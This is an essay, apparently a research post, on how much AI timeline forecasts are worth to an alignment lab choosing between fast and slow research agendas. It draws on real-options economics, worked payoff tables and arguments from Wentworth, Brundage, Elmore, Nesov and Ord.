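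Wentworth called this a crux. He expected most important foundational progress to come from "convergent subproblems", his term for obstacles that block many approaches at once. Solving one improves several strategies, so the work has benefits along the way. His example was his own research on abstraction, which grew out of thinking about agents and later looked useful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. If foundational work would help only one approach, he doubted that it was on the right path.

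The disagreement is about how much an unfinished slow agenda is worth if the milestone comes soon. In the example with the fast and slow agendas, it was worth 10 units, compared with 60 for the fast agenda. The next table varies that figure for a lab that thinks "soon" and "late" equally likely.

| Unfinished slow agenda is worth | Switching point | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% forecast |
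|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 20 | 11 |
| 25 | 53.3% | 17.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 66.7% | 10 | 4 |
| 55 | 88.9% | 2.5 | 0 |

The forecast can still have value if Wentworth is partly right. If the unfinished work is worth 25 units, the forecast is worth almost as much as before. It loses all its value only when the unfinished work is nearly as good as the fast agenda. One researcher's experience with abstraction is weak evidence that foundational work in general is that useful.

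Jacob Cannell raised a different problem in the same discussion, and Wentworth did not reply to it. Scientists make the early, abstract contributions to a technology, and engineers make the late ones. By the time the Wright brothers were testing aircraft, the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old, and it had long been too late for a theorist to influence the outcome. Cannell thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, most of the key theory already existed, and that if it was less than five years away, a researcher might do best to become an engineer or get to know the people building it.

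Cannell's argument makes more distant arrival dates relevant. If training a theorist takes five years, and developers stop absorbing new theory five years before AGI arrives, the theorist has to start ten years ahead, so the difference between 10 and 30 years matters after all. The argument is most convincing for theory meant to shape the design of the first AGI, because a lab can add methods for testing or monitoring a finished system much later.

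### Dates as clues to the design

Daniel Paleka said that an early AGI would probably resemble current models. In the exchange that followed, Adam Jermyn argued that timelines help predict AGI's design, since a long wait gives people time to invent new designs. Wentworth answered that the causation runs the other way, because the date depends on which design succeeds first. But he accepted a narrower version of Jermyn's claim, that the time the current design would need to reach AGI helps determine whether another design gets there first.

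Jermyn also gave a case where the date itself is informative. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips, AGI would come much later for reasons unrelated to its design, and the delay would give researchers time to find more efficient designs.

Much timeline research still counts as useful under the narrower version of the argument, because forecasters who extrapolate from current AI systems are estimating roughly the quantity that Wentworth agreed was useful.

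His preferred alternative, studying directly which design will succeed first, also has a drawback. Thane Ruthenis warned in reply to Wentworth that such research is the main way to accidentally give the AI industry ideas, because it produces simple, easily tested suggestions for improving existing designs. This problem, in which safety research also speeds up AI capabilities, is called capability spillover, and a forecast that gives only dates carries less risk of it.

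### Plans that suit any date

A month before Wentworth's post, Brundage (2022) made a broader case, covering policy as well as research, in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*. He argued that surveys and forecasting models had already shown that AGI this century was plausible, and that more of them would persuade few of the remaining doubters. The next steps he listed included better risk assessment, more cooperation between developers, capable people in government and basic safety research. He argued that all of these were worth doing quickly, and that the timeline would matter only if the choice was between extremes such as one year and 100 years.

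Brundage's best evidence came from OpenAI, where he and his colleagues were highly confident, and correct, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. The forecast did not help them prepare much, because they still had to analyse each system once it existed and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. This is one insider's recollection, but it is useful because a more accurate forecast would not have solved the problem.

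A LessWrong copy of the post opens with a notice from someone who no longer stands by it. That person is almost certainly the cross-poster and not Brundage, because the copy is a link post, its edits also withdraw support for a forecasting report by someone else, and neither statement appears in the original.

One commenter went further than Brundage and thought nearly all timeline research so far had been unhelpful. The exception was work that raised people's estimate of AGI by 2100 from 1% to 10% or more, because 10% is enough to put alignment at or near the top of someone's priorities. The commenter cared much less whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was one-third or two-thirds. But these thresholds are for deciding whether to work on alignment at all. An alignment lab has already decided that and still has to choose an agenda.

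Another commenter, who had a technical research agenda, gave thresholds for that choice. With five years left, they would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their flaws. With ten, they would look for conceptual progress to scale up later, and with twenty they would put more effort into mentoring and building the field. They guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would also find better timeline forecasts useful for choosing problems. They thought the difference between 5 and 10 years mattered a lot, and the difference between 20 and 25 much less. If they are right, the best choice changes at least once beyond Wentworth's five years, but a forecast would have to change the estimate of the remaining time by a large factor to affect it.

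Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that an intervention that depends on every small update to a forecast is probably too fragile to be worth working on. She said her own work, campaigning for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, made sense under a wide range of timelines. She had seen people drop projects whose impact might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. In her view, they had ignored the good a project does before its peak and the chance that AI would arrive later than the median forecast.

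Elmore's advice holds if a plan is the best one at every plausible date, because then it has no switching point. A plan that is merely good at every date can still have one. Suppose the lab had a third agenda, worth 45 units if the milestone comes soon and 65 if it comes late. At even odds it would be the best choice, with an expected value of 55. But the lab would still switch to the fast agenda after a "soon" report from the 80% forecaster and to the slow one after a "late" report, so the forecast would be worth 6 units. If the third agenda were instead worth 55 and 70, the lab would keep it after either report, and the forecast would be worth nothing.

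Several people who replied to Elmore doubted that even a pause campaign was so independent of dates. Its best strategy might depend on whether the current US administration would make the key decisions and how soon an alarming incident was likely. Dates might also affect how fast the campaign should spend its limited funds.

### The same horizons in late 2026

In 2022 Wentworth could treat the 18-month horizon as nearly irrelevant because, he said, most people who estimated timelines were very confident that nothing decisive would happen within it. He accepted that dates would matter if the probability of a decisive event in that period became nontrivial. Counting from December 2026, 18 months ends in June 2028 and five years ends at the end of 2031.

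Some forecasters now put much of their probability before the earlier of those dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

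Other forecasts are more spread out. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Even this forecast puts about a quarter of the probability within Wentworth's shorter horizon and roughly 40% within the longer one.

By Wentworth's own test, dates have become relevant to alignment research. Lifland and colleagues give a range of 35% to 65%, which includes two of the switching points in the table of unfinished agendas, 44.4% and 53.3%. With the table's payoffs, a lab at one end of the range would choose the slow agenda and a lab at the other end would choose the fast one. The payoffs are invented, but real labs that disagree this much about the next year could easily be on opposite sides of a real switching point.

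The forecasts have also moved far enough to matter. One member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of late 2029 for AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers, but this had moved to mid-2028 by AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's estimate. A lab that relied on the August forecast might have chosen differently three months later, which is reason both to want new forecasts and to be wary of trusting the latest one.

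The period in which a forecast is worth buying may be short. Once a lab is nearly certain of an early arrival, another forecast is unlikely to change its mind, as with Wentworth's lab in 2022. Jurkovic (2026) is already close to that point in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, and that preventing a catastrophe could require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He therefore thinks technical researchers outside the labs should measure how much of AI research is automated and gather evidence of danger, while some people work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers.

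Jurkovic also wants campaigners to press the labs and California's state government for a pause, and to focus on Washington only if a severe incident occurs in the next six months. Elmore's goal stays the same when timelines change, but whom to lobby depends on the date. A lab may likewise have to change its agenda even if its goals stay the same.

### What a defender could answer

In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth writes that even if timelines are short, he still mostly intends to work on foundational questions "until very late in the game". He expects to hand some of the work to AI by then, but thinks human understanding will remain the main constraint, because people will have to distinguish real progress from plausible nonsense. This makes foundational work highly valuable even if AGI comes early. But someone still has to judge when that late stage has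 begun, and if Lifland and colleagues are right, it may have begun already.

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) also defends long-horizon research, on related grounds. If AI systems take over alignment research, they can continue agendas that people left unfinished. Even a very incomplete theory gives the AI systems a direction. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies even if people had no hope of finishing the work themselves for decades.

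Commenters on Nesov's post pointed out that the AI has to be trustworthy, the theory has to point in the right direction, and someone has to give the agenda enough computing power. One thought that lab leaders would have to be convinced, while another replied that outside researchers could use whatever models were publicly available. A third guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. That would reduce the slow agenda's 80 units to 8, close to the 10 in the original example, and the forecast would keep its value.

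A defender could also argue that the horizons are shrinking. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers experiments the most obvious part of alignment research for current AI to automate, since an agent can already design and run some of them. If AI does much of the building and testing, an 18-month horizon might shrink to six months, and Wentworth agreed in 2022 that faster implementation would shorten the period in which dates matter. A six-month horizon would end in June 2027. The simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but these are central estimates, so there is still a good deal of probability that it arrives by June 2027.

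Automation may shorten some kinds of work more than others. Cotton-Barratt groups the design of tests and measures with conceptual research because automating either requires similar abilities. A lab that expects cheap automated experiments soon therefore has a reason to do conceptual work now and leave many experiments until later, which is close to what Wentworth recommends.

For some researchers, the design of AGI matters so much more than its date that even a large change in timelines might not change their agenda. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, reports the same main threat model as in 2019. He believes that human intelligence depends on a different and more powerful learning algorithm than large language models, and he works on the dangers of AI built that way. A forecast that language models will automate AI research in 2027 would not contradict that belief, but it could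 change his plans if automated researchers were likely to discover the algorithm sooner, or if language models became dangerous first.

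## The case for staging the investment instead

A lab can accept that dates matter and still decline to buy a forecast, because some of the information in it will be public in a year or two. The lab can start a small version of an agenda now and watch how fast AI improves. This gives it a real option to expand the work later or drop it.

Economists took the idea from finance. A call option on a share is the right to buy the share later at a fixed price. The owner gains if the share rises, and loses only what the option cost if the share falls. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm that could build a factory is in a similar position. It can spend the money now or later, but once it does, it no longer has the choice. A steel plant can only make steel, so its owner can't recover the cost if demand for steel collapses. Most of an alignment lab's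 spending is on staff, and Pindyck adds that hiring can be partly irreversible too, because it is expensive to recruit, train and dismiss people.

### What the right to wait is worth

In Pindyck's simplest example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

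If the firm builds today, it can expect revenue worth $1,100, for a gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gains $850 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is better by $86, even though building today would be profitable.

We can split that $86 into a benefit and a cost. If the firm had to build next year whatever the price, the project would be worth only $273 today, so a year's delay costs a little over $27. But a firm that sees the price first can avoid building in the bad case, where it would lose $250. Avoiding that loss is worth nearly $114 today. This is the value of perfect information about next year's price for a firm that hasn't yet committed. Environmental economists, who met the same problem in decisions about land, call it quasi-option value. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), an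 early version of their work on waiting, gives the example of a canal through the Everglades. A government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the wetland, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

The firm can therefore get information before committing either by waiting, which delays the factory, or by buying a forecast, which costs money. Waiting is sometimes not worth the delay. If the factory cost less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise were above 88%, the firm should build today.

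### How large a margin to demand

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a firm that never reaches that point. The value of its project, V, keeps rising and falling by random percentages, and the firm can pay a fixed cost, I, to start the project whenever it likes. The solution became standard through Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. The firm should invest when

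V ≥ [β ÷ (β − 1)] × I

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The cost of waiting, δ, is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up for each year it waits. When δ is positive, β is greater than 1, so the firm should invest only if the project is worth more than the investment by some margin. Higher volatility lowers β and raises that margin.

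In Pindyck's base case, r and δ are both 4%. At 20% volatility, β is 2 and the project must be worth 2.0 times its cost before the firm starts. At 40%, β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth 3.7 times its cost.

The margin nearly disappears when waiting means losing a lot of value. If δ is 20% and volatility is 20%, the firm should start once the project is worth 1.12 times its cost, which is close to the ordinary rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs. A near deadline has the same effect on research, because each year of delay uses up much of the time in which the results would be useful.

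A deadline can also end the option to invest. In their 1982 version, McDonald and Siegel let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as it might if a competitor launched something better. The yearly chance of such a drop has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The arrival of AGI could likewise make alignment research worthless if nobody has started it. The next table applies their result, assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, that r and δ are otherwise 4%, and that the project's value has no trend while the lab waits.

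| Median arrival of AGI | Required value ÷ cost, 20% volatility | Required value ÷ cost, 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 30 years | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A lab that shortens its median forecast from 30 years to 3 should therefore be much less willing to delay projects that are already worth doing. But an early arrival also makes the slow, foundational agenda less valuable, perhaps worth less than it costs, so the shorter forecast doesn't by itself justify starting it.

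The exact multiples deserve little trust. Nobody trades alignment research, so a lab can't observe how much its value fluctuates. Pindyck also points out that when no traded asset carries the same risk as a project, finance theory can't supply the right discount rate. But the behaviour of ordinary firms gives some support for the direction of the effect. Li, James and colleagues (2007), reviewing the field in *Real Options*, describe a study of Italian manufacturers by Guiso and Parigi. Raising a firm's uncertainty about demand from the average to the 95th percentile cut its planned investment by about 15%, and the effect was clearest among firms whose equipment would be hard to resell.

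### What a lab can only learn by starting

A firm can learn the price of widgets by waiting, but somebody has to build an untested design to find out whether it works. *Investments of uncertain cost* (Pindyck, 1993) distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and it shrinks only as the work proceeds. Input cost uncertainty is about things like wages and material prices, which change whether or not the firm invests. Li and colleagues explain that input cost uncertainty is a reason to wait, while technical uncertainty is a reason to start.

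Suppose a line of research would produce results worth 90 units and would cost a total of either 50 or 150, with equal probability. The expected cost is 100, so the project looks like a loss. But suppose the first 10 units of spending reveal the true cost. If it is 50, the lab spends another 40 and gets the results. If it is 150, the lab stops. The lab gains 15 units on average, and it could not have learned the true cost by waiting. Li and colleagues credit Roberts and Weitzman (1981) with the general result that a project with a negative expected return can be worth starting if early work reduces uncertainty about its cost and the firm can stop midway.

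An alignment lab faces both kinds of uncertainty. The arrival date of AGI is like the price of materials, since it becomes clearer with time whatever the lab does. The technical uncertainty is whether foundational research can explain what it means for a learning system to have a goal. Timeline forecasts won't resolve that, and a lab that waits will learn little about it unless other people do the research.

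Long lead times can also favour an early start. In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that when a project takes years to complete and the firm can abandon it, more uncertainty may make the firm invest sooner. To see why, suppose the widget factory now takes a year to build, and the firm pays $100 at the start and $700 at the end but can stop before the second payment.

| Next year's price | Start now | Wait a year, then start |
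|---|---|---|
| $150 or $50 | $332 | $347 |
| $200 or $0 | $582 | $574 |

The firm should wait under the narrower range of prices but start now under the wider one, even though the average price is the same. A firm that has already started can sell at the high price a year earlier, and that extra year is worth more the higher the price might be. However far the price falls, the firm loses only its $100. A foundational agenda with a ten-year lead time has a similar structure, provided that the first step is cheap and the lab really would stop.

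### Deadlines and rivals

The standard rule assumes the firm can wait forever. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) adds a deadline. In its example, a firm receives 3,000 units if it finishes a research project within 20 periods, and nothing if it doesn't. The firm can spend up to 500 a period on progress and must pay 5 a period to keep the project alive. The expected cost of finishing rises and falls at random.

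When the deadline is far away, the firm should do the work only if the remaining cost is below 1,934. Otherwise it should pay the 5 units and hope that the cost falls. As the deadline approaches, the highest cost it should accept first rises to 2,361, because the value of waiting shrinks faster than the value of going ahead, and then declines. The peak comes at around the point where the firm has just enough time left to do the work, about five periods in this example. Close to the deadline, it should even pursue projects that it can finish in time only with luck.

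For a lab, this means staging is useful for a limited period. If the slow agenda takes ten years and the milestone is fifteen years away, the lab can usefully put off the decision for about five years. After that it should either commit fully or drop the agenda. But unlike Rötzer's firm, the lab doesn't know its deadline, so even if it stages its investment, it may want a forecast to help it decide when to stop waiting.

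Rivals create a less certain deadline. *Valuation of an R&D project with three types of uncertainty* (Nishihara, 2017) models a firm whose research takes two to four years. A hidden competitor will finish a similar technology in five years on average, and if the competitor finishes first, the technology loses half its value. While this threat remains, the firm should start once the expected profit, after costs, is 1.32 times the cost. If the competitor succeeds before the firm has started, the firm no longer risks being beaten and should wait until the expected profit is 4.24 times the cost.

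A greater threat from the competitor should make the firm start sooner only up to a point. As the competitor's yearly rate of success rises from zero to about 13.5%, the firm should become more willing to start. At that rate, the competitor has an even chance of finishing within roughly five years. Above it, the firm should become less willing to start, because the competitor is too likely to finish during the firm's own research.

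Alignment labs don't compete in this way, since another lab's solution would help everyone. Instead, a lab's project can lose value if the milestone arrives before the results do. If this is right, then as timelines shorten, a lab should at first become more willing to start a long project and then less willing. The turning point depends on how long the research takes and how much the results would be worth after the milestone.

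Nishihara also finds that uncertainty about how long the research will take is a reason to start sooner, especially when the threat is serious. Suppose the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within three years. A project that takes exactly three years has a 50% chance of finishing before the milestone arrives. A project that is equally likely to take one year or five has a 55% chance, because finishing two years early raises the chance more than finishing two years late lowers it.

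Competition can push companies into investing before they have learned enough. *R&D Option Strategies*, by Smit and Trigeorgis, models how rivals can escape this pressure and keep more of the benefit of waiting by setting up a joint research venture. Alignment labs have an easier route, because one lab can run a small trial of an agenda and publish what it learned. The others then don't have to pay for a trial of their own.

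### A pilot of the slow agenda

We can add staging to the example of the fast and slow agendas. The lab starts the fast agenda and spends 4 units on a pilot of the slow one, perhaps by hiring two or three researchers to map the problem and recruit contacts. After a year, published test results and other people's forecasts give the lab a free signal about the milestone that is right 80% of the time. If the lab then switches to the slow agenda, the pilot's head start lets it keep 90% of that agenda's payoff.

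If the signal is "soon", the lab stays with the fast agenda, which is worth 56. If the signal is "late", it switches to the slow agenda, which is now worth 59.4 but would have been worth 66 if the lab had started with it. The average is 57.7, and subtracting the pilot's cost leaves 53.7. That is better than the 50 units the lab would expect from the fast agenda alone.

A lab that buys an 80% forecast today expects 61 units before paying for it. Having the staged plan available reduces the forecast's value from 11 units to 7.3. At a price of 9 units, the forecast is therefore worth buying only if the lab can't stage its investment.

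The figure of 7.3 holds even if the forecast and the free signal are independent. Suppose the lab buys the forecast and later receives a signal that contradicts it. The lab is then back at even odds, but it has already spent a year on one agenda, and with these payoffs it would gain nothing by switching.

The result does depend heavily on how much the lab keeps when it switches.

| Share of payoff kept after switching | Value of staged plan | Value of buying the forecast now |
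|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 53.7 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 50.4 | 10.6 |
| 75% | 48.8 (worse than the fast agenda alone) | 11.0 |

The pilot is not worth its cost if the lab would keep less than about 79% of the payoff. With these payoffs, the pilot must also raise the share kept by at least 12 percentage points. A lab that could keep 80% without any preparation should skip the pilot and wait for the signal, which would give it 54.4.

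The free signal also has to be accurate and arrive early. If the lab keeps 90% of the payoff but the signal is right less than 71% of the time, the staged plan does worse than the fast agenda alone. If each year of delay reduces the slow agenda's payoff by another tenth, a signal that takes much more than two years arrives too late.

The order of the agendas matters too. If the lab starts with the slow agenda and switches to the fast one when the signal is "soon", the year's delay would halve the fast agenda's payoff, because a "soon" milestone is two years away. This plan is worth 49, slightly less than ignoring the signal and staying with the fast agenda.

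So far the pilot has only prepared the lab to switch. It becomes much more valuable if it also resolves some technical uncertainty. Suppose the slow agenda's payoff of 80 when the milestone is late is the average of two equally likely payoffs, 150 if its ideas work and 10 if they don't. Suppose also that a year of the pilot shows whether the ideas work. The lab then switches only if the signal is "late" and the ideas work, and the staged plan is worth 62.45.

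A forecast would still help this lab. If it bought the forecast and the result was "late", it would start the slow agenda at full scale and return to the fast one after a year if the ideas had failed. It would expect 68 units, so the forecast is worth 5.55. The pilot's information about the research itself adds 8.75 to the staged plan, more than the forecast adds. A lab that knows little about whether its slow agenda is feasible may do better to spend money on finding that out first.

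### If-then commitments as exercise rules

Some AI developers have published safety frameworks that contain if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. In options terms, the stated level is the threshold at which the developer exercises its option, and the safeguards are the project it then pays for. Like McDonald and Siegel's rule, the commitment depends on a threshold rather than a date, so the developer can decide in advance what it will do without predicting when.

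Staging the investment with a capability trigger still requires a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. If they take a year, the trigger has to go off at least a year before the developer needs them. Suppose the developer measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and this length doubles every four months. It would double three times in a year, so the developer should set the trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level.

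If progress speeds up and the length doubles every three months, that trigger gives only nine months' warning. A trigger at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level would give a full year. If progress doesn't speed up, the lower trigger gives sixteen months' warning, and the developer pays for its safeguards four months early. A developer that tests its models every six months might not detect the crossing for almost that long, so it should plan for eighteen months of warning. At the original pace, that requires a trigger at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level.

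The developer therefore still needs to forecast how long AI will take to get from the trigger to the dangerous level. This is a more modest forecast than the date of a distant milestone and easier to check against recent experience, but it can still be wrong. If Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, as METR estimated, a trigger that the company set using the historical rate gives about half the intended warning.

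An alignment lab can write similar rules for its own research. It might decide that once AI agents can carry out a month of research without help, it will stop recruiting for ten-year projects and move its theorists to testing and monitoring. The fast agenda takes about a year to produce usable results, and reassigning people also takes time, so the lab should choose a trigger that it expects to see more than a year before the milestone.

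Triggers work badly if AI improves in a sudden jump. A lab that sees the trigger and the milestone in the same month gains nothing from its rule, and the free signal in the staged example would be just as useless. The case for staging is strongest when progress is gradual enough for intermediate results to help predict what comes next.

### Projects that nobody stops

Like a forecast, a staged plan is worth less if the lab's leaders may not act on what they learn. In a 2004 critique of real options in business strategy, Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued that organisations often fail to abandon their projects. Unlike a financial option, a research project has no fixed expiry date. Its staff can ask for another year, change the goal or find a new use for the work, so it is hard to prove that the project has failed. A firm that starts many small projects as options may keep funding all of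 them.

In the staged example, a lab that hears "late" but stays with the fast agenda gets 44 instead of the 59.4 it would get by switching. If c is the chance that its leaders would switch, the staged plan is worth 46 + 7.7c. The pilot is worth running only if c is above about 52%, so at even odds the lab would do slightly better without it.

The electronics company Philips offers a good example of options thinking inside a large research organisation. Pennings and Lint (1997), in *The option value of advanced R & D*, worked with the company to value 17 research projects. They describe one of these, using stylised figures, in which Philips was developing an optical tape that could store about a hundred times as much data as a compact disc. The research would take until 2000, when managers expected the business to be worth 1,200 million guilders and the factories and launch to cost 1,400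 million. By the ordinary rule, Philips should have dropped the project.

But Philips would have to spend the 1,400 million only if the prospects improved. To estimate how much the prospects might change, Pennings and Lint collected 17 events in the multimedia business over about five years, including alliances, technological breakthroughs and discussions about technical standards. Senior managers judged how much each event had changed the value of the company's projects. Their judgments implied a volatility of about 20% a year, which made the option worth 33.1 million guilders, the most that Philips should have spent on the research.

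The same paper contains evidence for Adner and Levinthal's objection. Senior managers told Pennings and Lint that they rarely revalued a project once it was under way. Philips committed most resources for a fixed period, and managers stopped early only when a competitor's move or some other event had made the work futile. An alignment lab that behaved like this would not recalculate a project's value when the free signal arrived.

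The valuation still holds despite this problem because Philips didn't have to close the research early to benefit from the option. It only had to refuse to spend another 1,400 million guilders at the end, about 42 times what the option was worth. Managers find it much easier to let a project lapse by withholding approval for a large new expense than to dismiss a team in the middle of its work.

Merck also used option methods for its research and, according to Pennings and Lint, used share-price volatility as a proxy for the volatility of a drug project's value. Drug companies have another advantage, which is that their projects pass through a series of tests and trials. *Evaluating Real Sequential R&D Investment Opportunities* (Adkins and Paxson, 2012) models such projects as a chain of stages, any of which can fail and end the project. A failed trial gives managers a reason to stop that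 is hard to dispute. Foundational alignment research has few such tests, so its supporters can nearly always say, perhaps correctly, that the important result is a year away.

Li and colleagues note that, under real-options theory, a firm may be right to keep a losing project alive because conditions could improve and restarting would be expensive. An outsider can't easily tell this kind of patience from a refusal to admit failure. They also describe experiments by Bragger and colleagues in which people ran a simulated marketing campaign. Participants took longer to quit and invested more often when their feedback was more variable, and they also took longer to quit when they couldn't buy information. That is some reason to think a forecast could be more useful when a lab reviews a project than when it starts one.

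An alignment lab can copy part of what makes the Philips case work by changing the default. In the staged example, the fast agenda continues unless the leaders close it in response to a "late" signal. They could instead fund it for one year at a time, so that its staff must apply for renewal after the signal arrives. Before the year begins, the leaders could write down which results would count as "late" and ask someone outside the fast agenda to judge them. But good researchers may not accept one-year contracts, and a lab that replaces half its staff every year will keep much less than 90% of any agenda's payoff.

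A lab that has not yet hired anyone can avoid this difficulty by buying its forecast first, because it then has no team to close, whichever report it receives. If its leaders would certainly switch later, the forecast is worth 7.3 units, as before. If the chance that they would switch is 75%, it is worth 9.2 units, and if the chance is 50%, it is worth the full 11. A lab with an established fast agenda doesn't get this benefit, because its leaders would have to close the same team to act on the forecast.

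## The case for planning across all dates at once

The staged plan works only if a fairly accurate signal about the milestone arrives within a year or two at no charge. But in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If he is right, a lab can't learn the date early enough by buying forecasts or by waiting, so it has to choose the mix of work that does best across all the dates it finds credible.

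### Broad timelines

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed people from several fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong.

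Even people known for short timelines spread their probability widely. In the forecast that Ord used, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord converts this into US presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. A planner who prepares only for the most likely term has a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

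Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from an idea to having a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he used to think there was no longer time to write another. He guesses that if someone's best option before allowing for timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for them.

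Let P be the chance that AI arrives before a slow project produces results, and let M be how many times as much good the slow project does as a quick one if it produces results in time. The slow project is better when M × (1 − P) is above 1. If P is 20%, M only has to be above 1.25. Ord thinks tenfold differences are not that uncommon, and a project with an M of 10 remains the better choice until P reaches 90%. Someone with such a project doesn't need a forecast, because almost any credible timeline leads to the same decision.

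Ord's examples of large multipliers are Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance. He co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation that now has more than 10,000 members. AI governance barely existed ten years ago. Both examples are successes, and a fair estimate of M would also have to include the organisations and fields that failed. Both also grew by recruiting people, and foundational alignment research doesn't obviously grow that way.

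### Mistakes in planning

In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord described several common planning mistakes. One is minimising regret instead of maximising impact. If transformative AI arrived while publishers were typesetting his next book, Ord would badly wish he had done something else. He thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they can imagine feeling like a "chump", which is no reason to turn down a project with higher expected value.

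The lab with the fast and slow agendas could make this mistake. If it prepares for the wrong date, it loses 40 units by going fast and 50 by going slow. A lab that minimizes its worst possible regret will therefore go fast, whatever the probabilities. Even if it were 90% sure of a late milestone, it would choose the fast agenda's expected 42 units over the slow agenda's 73.

Another mistake is to treat "we don't know" as permission to assume whatever is convenient. Ord compares our situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, because it would then have no time to build defenses. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, though these will protect it only if the eruption comes late.

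Ord also objects to forecasting when developers could build transformative AI rather than when they will. Suppose governments agree to delay it, and it still doesn't exist in 2035. A lab that had planned around technical feasibility would have spent the years until then adjusting current alignment methods and ignored approaches that take longer but might offer better guarantees. Ord's example is the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ord adds that this work could make a delay more likely, since governments have more reason to wait if researchers are developing a safer approach.

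Wiblin replied that technical feasibility still matters because it sets the deadline for deciding whether to go ahead. A lab may need both dates. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues leave out any deliberate slowdown, so a lab that relies on them has to add its own estimate of how likely one is.

### Whether one lab should divide its staff

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do much too little of this. People already working on AI safety may be going beyond hedging and betting on an early date, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

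His advice is mostly about the combined effort of everyone in the field. Whether a single lab should divide its own staff depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose our lab splits its staff evenly between the two agendas, and each half produces half of its agenda's full payoff. The split is then worth 35 units if the milestone comes soon and 60 if it comes late, for an average of 47.5. The fast agenda alone is worth 50, so the lab loses by splitting.

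Now suppose output grows with the square root of staff, so half the staff produce 71% of the payoff. Let F and S be the expected payoffs of the fast and slow agendas at full staff. The lab maximizes its expected payoff by putting a share F² ÷ (F² + S²) of its people on the fast agenda, which gives √(F² + S²). Without a forecast, F is 50 and S is 45, so the lab puts 55% of its people on the fast agenda and expects 67.3 units.

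This lab gains much less from a forecast than a lab that can run only one agenda. It would put 84% of its staff on the fast agenda after a "soon" report from the 80% forecaster, and 31% after a "late" report. Its expected payoff rises to 70.1, so the forecast is worth 2.9 units, compared with 11 for the single-agenda lab. Perfect information is worth 7.9 units to this lab and 20 to the single-agenda lab. If returns diminish as quickly as in Cook's best guess, the 80% forecast is worth only about 1.5 units to this lab.

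That is a strong argument for planning across dates, but it applies only to labs large enough to run two programmes. If a lab splits six researchers evenly, three may be too few to make progress on either agenda. The lab should then pick one agenda and rely on other labs for the rest of the portfolio.

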